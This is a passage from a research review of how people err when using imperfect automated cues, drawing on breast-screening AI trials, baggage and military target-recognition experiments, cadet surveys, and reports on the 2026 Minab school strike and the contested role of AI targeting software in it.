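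However, students missed 11 per cent of correctly marked cancers in the confirm mode, against 6 per cent with the automatic display. These extra misses would outweigh the mode's benefit if the software marked many more cancers correctly. On Kunar's averages, that would happen once somewhere between 75 and 85 per cent of cancers had a correct box.

Neither experiment had a condition without software, so they cannot show whether the students would have done better alone. Kunar's group had tested that earlier, and reported that correct marks helped people find rare cancers while wrong or missing marks greatly increased misses. Song and Wolfe cite an experiment on road hazards with a similar result. Spatial cues that were right only half the time made people faster at locating hazards, but wrong cues drastically reduced accuracy.

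### Aids for baggage screeners

Experiments on automated aids for baggage screening mostly do not reproduce the rarity of real targets. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of which contained one. The novices searched by moving a small window over a greyed-out image, which let the researchers measure how much of the image each person uncovered. The aid labelled each bag as a whole "threat" or "no threat" and was right 85 per cent of the time. It missed 1 threat in 30 and gave false alarms on 8 harmless bags in 30.

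Participants judged 86.3 per cent of bags correctly with the aid and 88.3 per cent without. The published averages imply that the whole drop in accuracy came from harmless bags. Participants found about 90 per cent of the weapons either way, but wrongly stopped about 17 per cent of harmless bags with the aid and 13 per cent without. When no weapon was present, they also ended the search earlier with the aid and uncovered less of the image.

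Far fewer than half of the bags at an airport contain a gun. If one in 1,000 did, this aid would give about 275 false alarms for every true one. If screeners behaved as these novices did, they would stop about 40 more harmless bags in every 1,000 without finding more weapons. They probably would not behave this way for long, because they would have good reason to ignore an alarm that is almost always false.

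The same experiment varied where weapons were likely to be. In each half of the session, 70 per cent of them lay in one quarter of the image. Participants found those weapons more often than the others (90.6 against 88.3 per cent) and after uncovering less of the bag. The difference in accuracy appeared only among people who had 5 seconds for each bag instead of 10. Under time pressure, people seem to search the most likely places first and may never reach the rest. An analyst who expects launchers near roads would similarly find them more often and with less searching when they were there, but would do worse when the enemy parked them elsewhere.

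Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested students and 30 certified screeners. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The aid marked something in every bag that contained a weapon, but sometimes it marked the wrong object, and it also marked some harmless bags. It improved the students' detection but not the screeners'.

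The screeners nevertheless agreed with the aid more often than the students did, both when it signalled a threat and when it did not. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts used it to confirm their own judgement. The study cannot show this because it counts every agreement as compliance or reliance. A screener who ignored the aid but recognised every weapon would still agree with all of its correct alarms.

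Here too, half the bags contained a weapon. Chavaillaz and colleagues justified this by arguing that prevalence changes people's response bias but not their ability to detect targets. Caruso and colleagues' pooled results support this claim for people working without an aid. With an aid, prevalence also changes the predictive value of each alarm, so a test with this many targets can show whether the aid helps people detect weapons, but not whether they will keep heeding it when weapons are rare.

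### A trial with 106,000 women

Fewer than one in 100 women who attend breast screening have a cancer to find. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a large trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening in which radiologists had help from artificial intelligence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers of recalls and readings.

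The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious places on the image. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, and the others went to one.

| | With the software | Two readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| **Share of cancers found at screening** | **80.5%** | **73.8%** |
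| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that revealed a cancer | 30% | 26% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with the software found more of the cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. In each group, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer were not recalled, so false alarms were no more common with the software. Screening programmes that introduced such software without randomisation report changes in the same direction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper of July 2026, cites two in which detection rose by 17 and 18 per cent and a larger share of the women recalled had cancer.

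The evidence that the software prevented harmful misses is weaker than the rise in detection suggests. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but over the next two years only 11 fewer appeared in that group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random groups of this size should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers must have had counterparts in the other group that were still undetected two years later. Some of those would have been found eventually, and others might never have made the woman ill. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits early detection.

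The trial compared two whole procedures, so how often a radiologist accepted a false mark or overlooked an unmarked cancer cannot be determined from its totals. A rough upper limit on the first error can be calculated. Judging by the number of readings, about 15 per cent of examinations, or 8,200, had a second reading. If these were the ones with a score of 10, nearly 7,900 of them were false alerts. The whole programme recalled only 772 women without cancer, so the clinics would have acted on at most about one false alert in ten, a much lower rate than among the radar analysts and sonar operators who judged military images.

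Omission errors remain possible. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in Sweden gave its highest score to 87.1 per cent of cancers found by screening, but to only 45.0 per cent of those that appeared between screenings. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 per cent but left the second almost unchanged at 44.5 per cent. The developers had improved the software mainly on cancers that people could already find, a choice Strigini and colleagues warned against on the basis of their calculation.

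### Why the clinic did better than the laboratory

Experience is the most obvious difference, but it cannot be the whole explanation. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the Swedish radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and that the researchers caution that less experienced readers might not do as well. Kunar's students had practised on a handful of examples. However, radiologists in the United States used an older generation of marking software for years, and large studies found little or no benefit. The certified baggage screeners gained nothing from their aid either.

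The Swedish software was also much more accurate than Kunar's aid. Kunar's boxes marked 60 per cent of cancers and 25 per cent of healthy images, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9. The newer version of the Swedish software would rank a random mammogram with cancer above a random healthy one 92.8 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1. Kunar made her aid poor on purpose, to produce enough wrong boxes to study their effect. But an accurate aid does not always help. The baggage aid that Rieger and colleagues tested scored about 2.6 on a similar measure, but novices did slightly worse with it than without it.

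Radiologists probably gained little from seeing a risk score instead of a box that is either present or absent, even though the score carries more information. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people who saw graded evidence did no better than those who saw only a verdict. The score may have helped more by directing second readings to the examinations most likely to contain a cancer. If the software sorted the Swedish cancers as it sorted those in the comparison of versions, about 4 per cent of the examinations with two readers contained a cancer, against 0.2 per cent of the rest.

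The gain was smaller in a reader study that changed only the display, described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging. The software raised the share of cancers found from 83 to 86 per cent and the share of healthy cases correctly cleared from 77 to 79 per cent, without increasing reading time. This suggests that much of the Swedish improvement came from the procedure, although the software and the cases were not necessarily comparable. The 77 per cent is also far below the 98.5 per cent in Sweden. Test sets contain many more cancers, and often harder healthy cases, so readers raise far more false alarms in a test than in a clinic.

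*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, which gave radiologists no cues. Software read each mammogram independently, and the radiologists could not see its results. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readings proved better than the conventional procedure. Hiding the results also means that the software cannot distract radiologists during the first look or lead them to stop early because it flagged nothing.

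### From cancers to launchers

The arithmetic is the same for launchers as for cancers. The criterion shift probably applies to both too, since it occurs in professionals and with many kinds of image. The success of the Swedish clinics shows that a cuer can be useful even when most of its alerts are false, provided that trained people have time to check them and a wrong recall leads to further tests rather than irreversible harm. An imagery cell that sends doubtful detections to a second analyst has similar safeguards, but a gunner who must decide in seconds does not.

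Conditions are also more stable in breast screening, where the share of women with cancer changes little from month to month. When an army moves from an empty desert to a defended town, prevalence may rise a hundredfold in a day, and the right criterion changes with it. Crews may also base their expectations on a briefing rather than on what they have seen. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a study of searches for explosive hazards, notes that these two kinds of expectation affect search differently.

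The software's error rates can change even in hospitals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system live at 12 British sites, the incoming images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. If the false-alarm rate of the cuer in the opening example rose from 5 to 10 per cent, its predictive value would fall from 27 to 16 per cent when 20 patches in 1,000 hold targets. Clinics can detect such a change because biopsies and later diagnoses eventually reveal most errors. Armies often never learn what was actually there, and their opponents change their appearance to defeat the software.

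Targets were common in all the best-known military cueing experiments. The rarest, the nuclear device in the headset experiments, still appeared on one trial in ten. None of these experiments came close to making targets as rare as they are on a long patrol or in a wide-area search. Other experiments may have done so, particularly unpublished military tests.

The main obstacle is the size of the study required. If one image in 1,000 contained a target and the software marked 90 per cent of targets, researchers would need a million images to observe how operators handle 100 uncued ones. The Swedish trial could study rare cancers because the clinics were screening the women anyway. An army could likewise insert recorded targets into analysts' ordinary work, with and without cues. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a similar practice at airports,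 which project fictional weapons into images of real bags. But airports do this partly to make threats more common and to give screeners feedback. An army that wanted to measure performance on rare targets would have to insert very few of them, so the study would take much longer.

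## Experiments that tried to reduce the errors

An army that cannot get better detection software can still change how its crews use the software they have. Experimenters have tried telling operators how often the software is right, displaying the strength of each detection, and withholding a cue until the operator has searched. Operators can also practise with faulty cues.

Some remedies reduce one kind of error but increase another. Operators who accept marks less readily will make fewer commission errors but reject more correct cues, while reporting unmarked objects more readily will reduce omission errors but raise more false alarms. A remedy can avoid this only by giving operators better information or getting them to look at more of the scene, which usually takes time.

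### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Canadian defence researchers studied a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to the person in the sights. A transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the device reports "unknown", which covers enemies, neutral people and friends without a working transponder. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) summarises three experiments with simulated versions of the device. In the experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), a "friendly" response was always right, so the device could mislead people only when it reported "unknown".

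Half of the participants in that experiment knew the predictive value of the "unknown" response. They trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately than the other participants, who found it hard to estimate how reliable the aid was.

The researchers judged how "appropriate" each person's reliance was by how close their criterion for shooting came to the best one, calculated from the share of enemies and the payoffs for right and wrong decisions. Moving closer to the best criterion can mean shooting more friends. In an invented example, 800 enemies and 200 friends come up as "unknown", and a soldier can tell them apart with a d′ of 2. A soldier who assumes that half are friends shoots 32 friends and lets 127 enemies go. One who knows the true share, and wants as few errors as possible, shoots 76 friends and lets 36 enemies go. Total errors fall from 159 to 112, but more than twice as many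 friends are shot. An army that considers a dead friend much worse than an escaped enemy would have to include that in the payoffs before calling the second soldier's reliance appropriate.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of displaying the reliability figure, including a pie chart and a mesh that degraded as reliability fell. According to Bryant, people relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with its identification of the person. The mesh also increased their sensitivity, which is the more valuable result because higher sensitivity can lower both kinds of error at once. Bryant's summary does not give how many friends and enemies people shot in either experiment.

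Information about the threat can also change the errors. In another experiment from the same project, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village after reading that there was, or was not, a general threat. When warned of a threat, they reported more people as hostile. They did not correctly identify significantly more of the actual enemies, and they mistook friends and neutral people for enemies slightly more often.

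In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three ways of stating a detector's reliability. Their 60 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, and could switch to another display to look for a person in four drone photographs. The detector sounded an alert when it recognised a threat. In a run of 50 trials, the less accurate of two versions sounded an alert for 13 of the 15 threats and gave 11 false alerts. For this version, one group knew only that the detector was right 74 per cent of the time. Another knew its predictive values, meaning that it was right 54 per cent of the time when it sounded an alert and 92 per cent of the time when it stayed silent. The third knew that it detected 87 per cent of threats and correctly stayed silent on 69 per cent of the other trials.

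| | Told overall reliability | Told predictive values | Told hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts accepted without looking | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Silences accepted without looking | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Implied false alerts accepted without looking (of 11) | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Implied unannounced threats missed without looking (of 2) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct detection decisions | 84% | 86% | 85% |
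| Combined score for both tasks (of 15) | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |

The third and fourth rows follow from the first two, because a student who has not looked cannot tell a true alert from a false one.

Students who knew the predictive values checked for threats far less often when the detector was silent, which left more time for tracking. Du and colleagues found no significant difference in detection accuracy between the groups. But the detector missed only two threats in 50 trials, so missing one more would lower a student's accuracy by just 2 percentage points. Judging by the checking rates, students who knew the predictive values missed about twice as many of these threats as the others. They probably made up for this by accepting fewer false alerts, although that difference could be due to chance.

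Missing threats when the aid was silent may have been sensible in this game. A look during silence had an 8 per cent chance of revealing a threat, worth at most 5 points, so it could gain no more than 0.4 points on average. Du and colleagues treated 92 per cent as the ideal rate for accepting silence, but matching the probability is not the best policy, because if nothing distinguishes one silent trial from another, a look is worthwhile on either all of them or none. A crew that may die if it misses a threat could be right to look every time, even when silence is 92 per cent reliable.

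This side effect is likely to be common. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that designers give target recognition systems a liberal threshold to reduce the risk of missing a target. An operator who is told the accurate predictive values of such a system has reason to doubt its marks and to trust their absence. Disclosure could therefore reduce commission errors while encouraging omission errors.

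Predictive values also go out of date when target prevalence changes. The detector's hit and correct-rejection rates could stay the same, but people have trouble working out predictive values from them. The students who knew only those two rates had the lowest combined scores. In an earlier monitoring experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson found no sign that knowing the hit rate helped either, though their comparison group came from a previous study. Software could calculate the predictive values for the crew if someone gave it a current estimate of prevalence.

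All of Du's students received some figure, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the three was better than none.

### Showing how strong each detection is

Unlike a reliability figure, which applies equally to every mark, a graded cue distinguishes strong detections from weak ones, for instance by labelling a likely target "warning" and a doubtful one "caution". In studies reviewed by Du and colleagues, people generally trusted and followed the stronger alerts more, but it is less certain that they then make fewer errors.

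Replacing a yes/no cue with a graded one may not improve performance much. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that the best possible performance with a yes/no cue is only slightly worse than the ideal with full information, so an experiment would need a great many trials to detect the difference. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) put rings on simulated sonar returns to show how likely each was to be a target, but the rings did not seem to improve people's ability to tell targets from noise. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also did no better with graded evidence than with a yes/no cue.

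Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, tested graded cues during multitasking. In four experiments, participants watched a cockpit display for collision threats while doing a tracking task or a memory task. When Colcombe lowered the alert threshold, the extra false alarms increased tracking errors and worsened memory. Using three alert stages instead of two did not reduce these effects, possibly because even a mild alert interrupts whatever the person is doing. The size of the effects is unsettled, because the later article by Wickens and Colcombe reported smaller tracking errors with a lower threshold.

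Stated confidence can also add errors. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, had 115 people look for hidden enemy targets in simulated radar images, most of them with advice from an aid that displayed its confidence as 25, 50 or 75 per cent. People made more false alarms when the stated confidence was higher, and more with an "expert" aid than with a "novice" one. Saying "target" more readily after confident advice is reasonable only if the advice is right as often as its stated confidence implies, and scores from detection software often don't match how often the software is right.

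When confidence ratings were low, however, people's trust was inappropriate. Spain attributes this to people judging the ratings by rough analogy instead of working out what the numbers implied. A 25 per cent rating for a yes/no answer literally means that the opposite answer is probably right, but few people are likely to read it that way.

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tried to make uncertain threat information easier to read. The 29 soldiers in their analysis did a modified version of the group's earlier checkpoint task, judging from camouflage whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy. In one block of trials, a plain box surrounded the figure. In the others, either a bar or a row of ten dots above the box filled in proportion to the estimated chance that the figure was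 an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the figure came closer.

Neither display reduced errors overall. The table gives the estimated error rates for figures whose camouflage was entirely friendly or entirely enemy. In the other trials, the camouflage mixed the two.

| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
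|---|---|---|
| 50 m, plain box | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m, box and bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m, box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m, plain box | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m, box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 m, box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With a plain box, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy" and were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues suggest that military training had taught the soldiers to avoid shooting friends. For figures that started at 75 metres, the bar and the dots removed this caution. "Enemy" answers became less reliable, and "friendly" answers stayed about as unreliable as before.

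Some of that change may be chance, because the 95 per cent intervals run from 6 to 34 per cent for the plain box and from 20 to 47 for the dots. The interval printed for the bar, 1 to 22 per cent, does not include the bar's own estimate and must be a misprint. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the software more when they cannot see the target well. That would be reasonable if the software could identify targets better than they could at that distance, but the simulated estimate was also at its worst there. Soldiers earned points in a game designed to make them decide quickly, and they answered after 3.3 seconds on average. A person walking briskly covers about six metres in that time, and waiting longer would have given the soldiers a better view and a better estimate.

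Every approaching soldier had a box, so the participants had to cope with misleading estimates but never with a missing box. Gardony and colleagues do not report how well the participants spotted the civilians in the windows, so it is unclear whether a changing bar beside the target made attentional tunnelling worse. They cite an experiment by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe in which showing the degree of uncertainty reduced tunnelling.

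Extra information also takes up space on the display. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* describes two ways to show uncertainty about target identities on a tactical map: a label, and a dot that reveals details when the user points at it. The dot keeps the map clearer, but a busy operator may never ask for the details. Kunar's students asked to see the software's marks on only about a third of trials. A designer could show some of the supporting evidence automatically, but that evidence can also mislead operators, as Entin's lists of closest matches did when the program was inaccurate.

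### Changing when the cue appears

If marks draw attention away from the rest of the image, the software can hide them until the operator has searched the image. Kunar's confirm mode did this and reduced missed cancers, but false marks still led to extra false alarms on healthy mammograms.

One would expect this result, because an operator who searches first can find unmarked targets before any mark cuts the search short, but still has to judge each mark when it appears. The delay also gives up much of the time that armies want the software to save. An analyst may have time for two passes over an image, but a gunner under fire needs the cue immediately.

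A more selective method uses an eye tracker and shows a cue only when the operator has not looked at something. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this in a simulated command post with 25 participants, mostly students with military training. Each participant protected a convoy with three simulated drone operators, using three large screens and a tabletop display. When a drone was lost or the convoy entered a missile's range, for example, the participant had three seconds to look at the relevant area. If they did not, the system displayed a message, a colour change or a blinking box.

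Participants scored higher with these cues than without them. The score was out of 100 and combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late air strikes reported. But the improvement appeared only among people who did the session without cues first. Those who began with cues did about equally well in both sessions.

Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues helped everyone. Suppose the cues add C points and practice adds P. People who start without cues then score C + P higher in their cued session, while those who start with cues score C − P higher in theirs. The second difference was close to zero, so the cues and practice may have raised scores by about the same amount. The average of the two differences still estimates C. Alternatively, the cues may help only people who already know the task. Testing separate groups with and without cues, all with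 the same practice, would show which explanation is right.

It is less clear how the cues worked. Afterwards, 88 per cent of participants said they had not noticed them. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may have used the information unconsciously. The cues also did not significantly change how soon people made their first decision after an interruption.

A follow-up, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), compared visual cues alone with the same cues plus a beep and a spoken message. The 35 participants scored about 9 points higher with sound. The difference was barely significant and came from a statistical model that also adjusted for eye-movement patterns. If the sound changed those patterns, the adjustment may have removed part of the sound's effect or distorted it. Every participant had cues in both sessions, so the experiment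 cannot show whether either kind was better than no cues.

Neither paper describes any false or missing cues. The simulation generated every event and used its record of them to determine when a cue was necessary. Real target recognition software has no such record. It could remind an analyst to look at a truck it had mistaken for a launcher, and it would give no reminder about a launcher it had failed to detect. Adding sound might make a false cue more harmful, since Colcombe found that auditory alerts tended to pull attention quickly to the alerted task at the expense of the other one.

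An eye tracker could help analysts find unmarked targets if the software pointed out areas they had neglected, whether or not it had detected anything there. Such reminders could have helped Setter's radar analysts find the vehicles they never looked at, but not any targets they looked at and judged harmless. Analysts would also need time to search more fully, and they would see more harmless objects that they could mistake for targets.

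Designers can also leave out unhelpful cues. In the first of their papers, Jei and colleagues describe an experiment by Frame and others in which people had to identify the essential elements of military scenes. Participants did better when the software highlighted only the most relevant elements, such as weapons and gas canisters, than when it highlighted every person and vehicle. Software that selects relevant elements this well would spare operators many useless checks. If it selects badly, it leaves more targets uncued.

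### Practice with faulty cues

Experiencing a failure changes how people watch an aid. In a review of earlier work, Colcombe writes that complacency does the most harm the first time an aid misses something. People have had no reason to check the aid until then. Complacency still does some harm on later misses, but trainers could at least arrange for the first miss to happen in a simulator.

But the lesson may be too general. Spain describes an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992) in which people ran a simulated juice-pasteurising plant for 60 trials while a pump periodically malfunctioned. Their trust fell in proportion to the size of the fault, and after severe faults it did not recover at once. A gunner who loses trust in this way after a string of false cues might search unmarked ground more thoroughly but also ignore correct cues.

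Lee and Moray later found that people's choice between manual and automatic control depended on the difference between their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Practice without cues could therefore matter as much as practice with bad ones, because it shows operators what they can find unaided. A crew that overestimates its own ability to spot targets will reject good cues even if it understands the software well.

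Another difficulty is that trainers have to exaggerate how often the aid fails. Du and colleagues gave each student eight practice trials with the detector: two correct alerts, two false alerts, two missed threats and two correct silences. Silence was therefore wrong half the time in practice, compared with 3 to 8 per cent of the time in the experiment. The researchers explained that the practice detector was only an illustration. An army could give its crews the same explanation, but they might still remember the failures better. Practising at realistic rates would take very long. With the cuer that left two targets unmarked in every 1,000 patches of ground, a trainee would have to search 5,000 patches to encounter ten unmarked targets.

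Monfort and colleagues also let everyone practise with a very poor version of their software before the tank search. Because everyone in each of these two experiments had the same practice, the results cannot show whether experiencing the software's failures reduced commission errors, omission errors or both. An experimenter could test this by giving one group practice with correct cues only, a second group practice with false cues and a third group practice with uncued targets, then testing everyone on the same scenes. If false alarms and misses affect people separately, practice with false cues should mainly reduce commission errors, and practice with uncued targets mainly omission errors. The experimenter would also have to retest the groups some months later, because a long period in which the software makes few mistakes could restore the old habits.

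## Survey experiments with cadets and reports from military operations

Military training might make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Two surveys, one of the public and one of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, used the same aircraft recognition task, so their results can be compared.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as "friendly" or "enemy". In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

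After answering, respondents usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. In about one round in nine, respondents received no advice and their first answer stood. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time regardless of how they had described the adviser.

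People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After advice from an algorithm, the rate depended on how familiar they were with AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, it rose from 19 per cent among the least familiar to a peak of 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. The rate also rose and then fell with factual knowledge of AI, from 22 per cent to 25 and then 16. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Few respondents were at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

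These rates combine changes to a right answer with changes to a wrong one, so a higher rate does not by itself show more automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn separated the two for people who had done badly during practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes made on an algorithm's advice were corrections, which is what someone would get by guessing at the aircraft and accepting advice indiscriminately. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections. They may have understood better when to doubt an algorithm, or looked at the aircraft more carefully.

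### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often someone changed an answer to match the algorithm's wrong advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

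| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after any advice, all rounds | 23% | 14% |
| Changed to a wrong answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Changed to a wrong answer, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

(The text of the paper gives overall rates of change about half as high as those in its summary tables, which appear in the second row.)

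Cadets made the error less than half as often as the public by either measure. The last row is more informative because the row above it includes rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make the error. The last row's figures come from a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4 to 12 per cent for the cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for the public. The cadets' figure is imprecise because they made the error only 20 times.

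Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public, although they say they cannot prove it. Their model gives little support for the role of AI exposure. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to make the error.

Skill at the task may matter more. With two possible answers, a score of 52 per cent is barely better than chance, so many members of the public were probably guessing even without a time limit. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice that might be good. The model adjusts for the practice score, but five answers are a very rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of its effect. Cadets may also have taken a survey from their own course director more seriously than the public took an online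 questionnaire.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but the tested advisers were no more accurate than the untested ones, so the cadets did not benefit from trusting them more.

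The paper also reports that cadets and the public were equally prone to "algorithm aversion", meaning that they rejected correct advice, in about 44 and 45 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice. Not all of these can have been real rejections. The cadets had 516 such rounds, and the advice was right in about 258 of them. If all 229 rejections the paper counts were real, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, which is hardly possible for people who got 77 per cent right during practice. The count must include many rounds in which a cadet was already right, received advice that agreed, and kept the answer. The survey therefore does not show whether cadets are more or less willing than the public to accept a correction.

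### What a changed answer measures

In the survey, each person judges the aircraft alone before seeing any advice, and wrong advice is no more common for aircraft that are hard to recognise. If a person then switches from a right answer to a wrong one, the advice is the likely cause. Many cueing experiments lack this strength.

It is not the only possible cause, because people sometimes have second thoughts. The rounds without advice don't show how often this happens, because respondents could not change their answers in those rounds.

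Unlike most users of aided target recognition, these respondents also committed themselves to an identification before the advice came. This may have led them to prefer their own judgement, as it seemed to in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues. The cadets' 8 per cent may therefore be well below the rate at which they would accept a false cue shown from the start. The time limit applied to the first identification, so the survey tests people who have had only a brief look, but it does not reproduce the pressure on a gunner who has to look, weigh the cue and shoot within the same few seconds.

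The design almost entirely excludes omission errors. Every round showed one aircraft, and respondents only had to classify it. They did not have to search for targets, and there was no unmarked target to overlook while they focused on a marked one. Kahn and colleagues say that they could test only errors of commission. A cadet who resists wrong advice about a visible aircraft might still stop searching a hillside once the software has marked two vehicles on it.

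### A missile battery and a warship

Surveys lack the stakes and pressure of real operations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can label each track as friendly, unknown or hostile, and can fire with or without a human decision.

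During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The brief reports that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified track. Army guidance made automatic mode the default, and critics said training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement.

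Confirming a false "hostile" label may not be a commission error, although the brief treats it as one. According to the brief's comparison, a Patriot operator who identifies a track by hand uses the same information as the software: the track's location and speed, its electronic emissions, and its reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. If the query failed, an operator without the label might also have called the aircraft hostile. A 2005 Defense Science Board review blamed a series of human and machine failures, including problems with the displays, software and operating procedures.

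In the Navy case, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to the brief, AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The crew accepted a false target, but this was not a commission error in the sense used here because their report contradicted the system's data.

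Kahn and colleagues argue from the two cases that organisations shape how much people trust automation, since Navy training favoured human decisions and Army practice favoured the machine. That is plausible, but a few disasters in different wars cannot show which policy causes fewer errors. Comparing the policies would also require knowing how many wrong labels Patriot crews rejected and how many correct ones Navy crews overruled without anyone dying.

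### The school in Minab

The Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The attack killed an estimated 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Critics soon suspected that the software had played a part in the school strike.

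Most published accounts of the Minab school strike point to old information. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a report that military investigators had provisionally held the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report of a missed note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and of computer systems that did not exchange data.

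Accounts of the software's role conflict. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It also said that Claude, the language model that worked with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Critics cited in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said that over-reliance on AI led to targeting errors. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* disagreed, and former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed.

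An official account could settle some of this. The military began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

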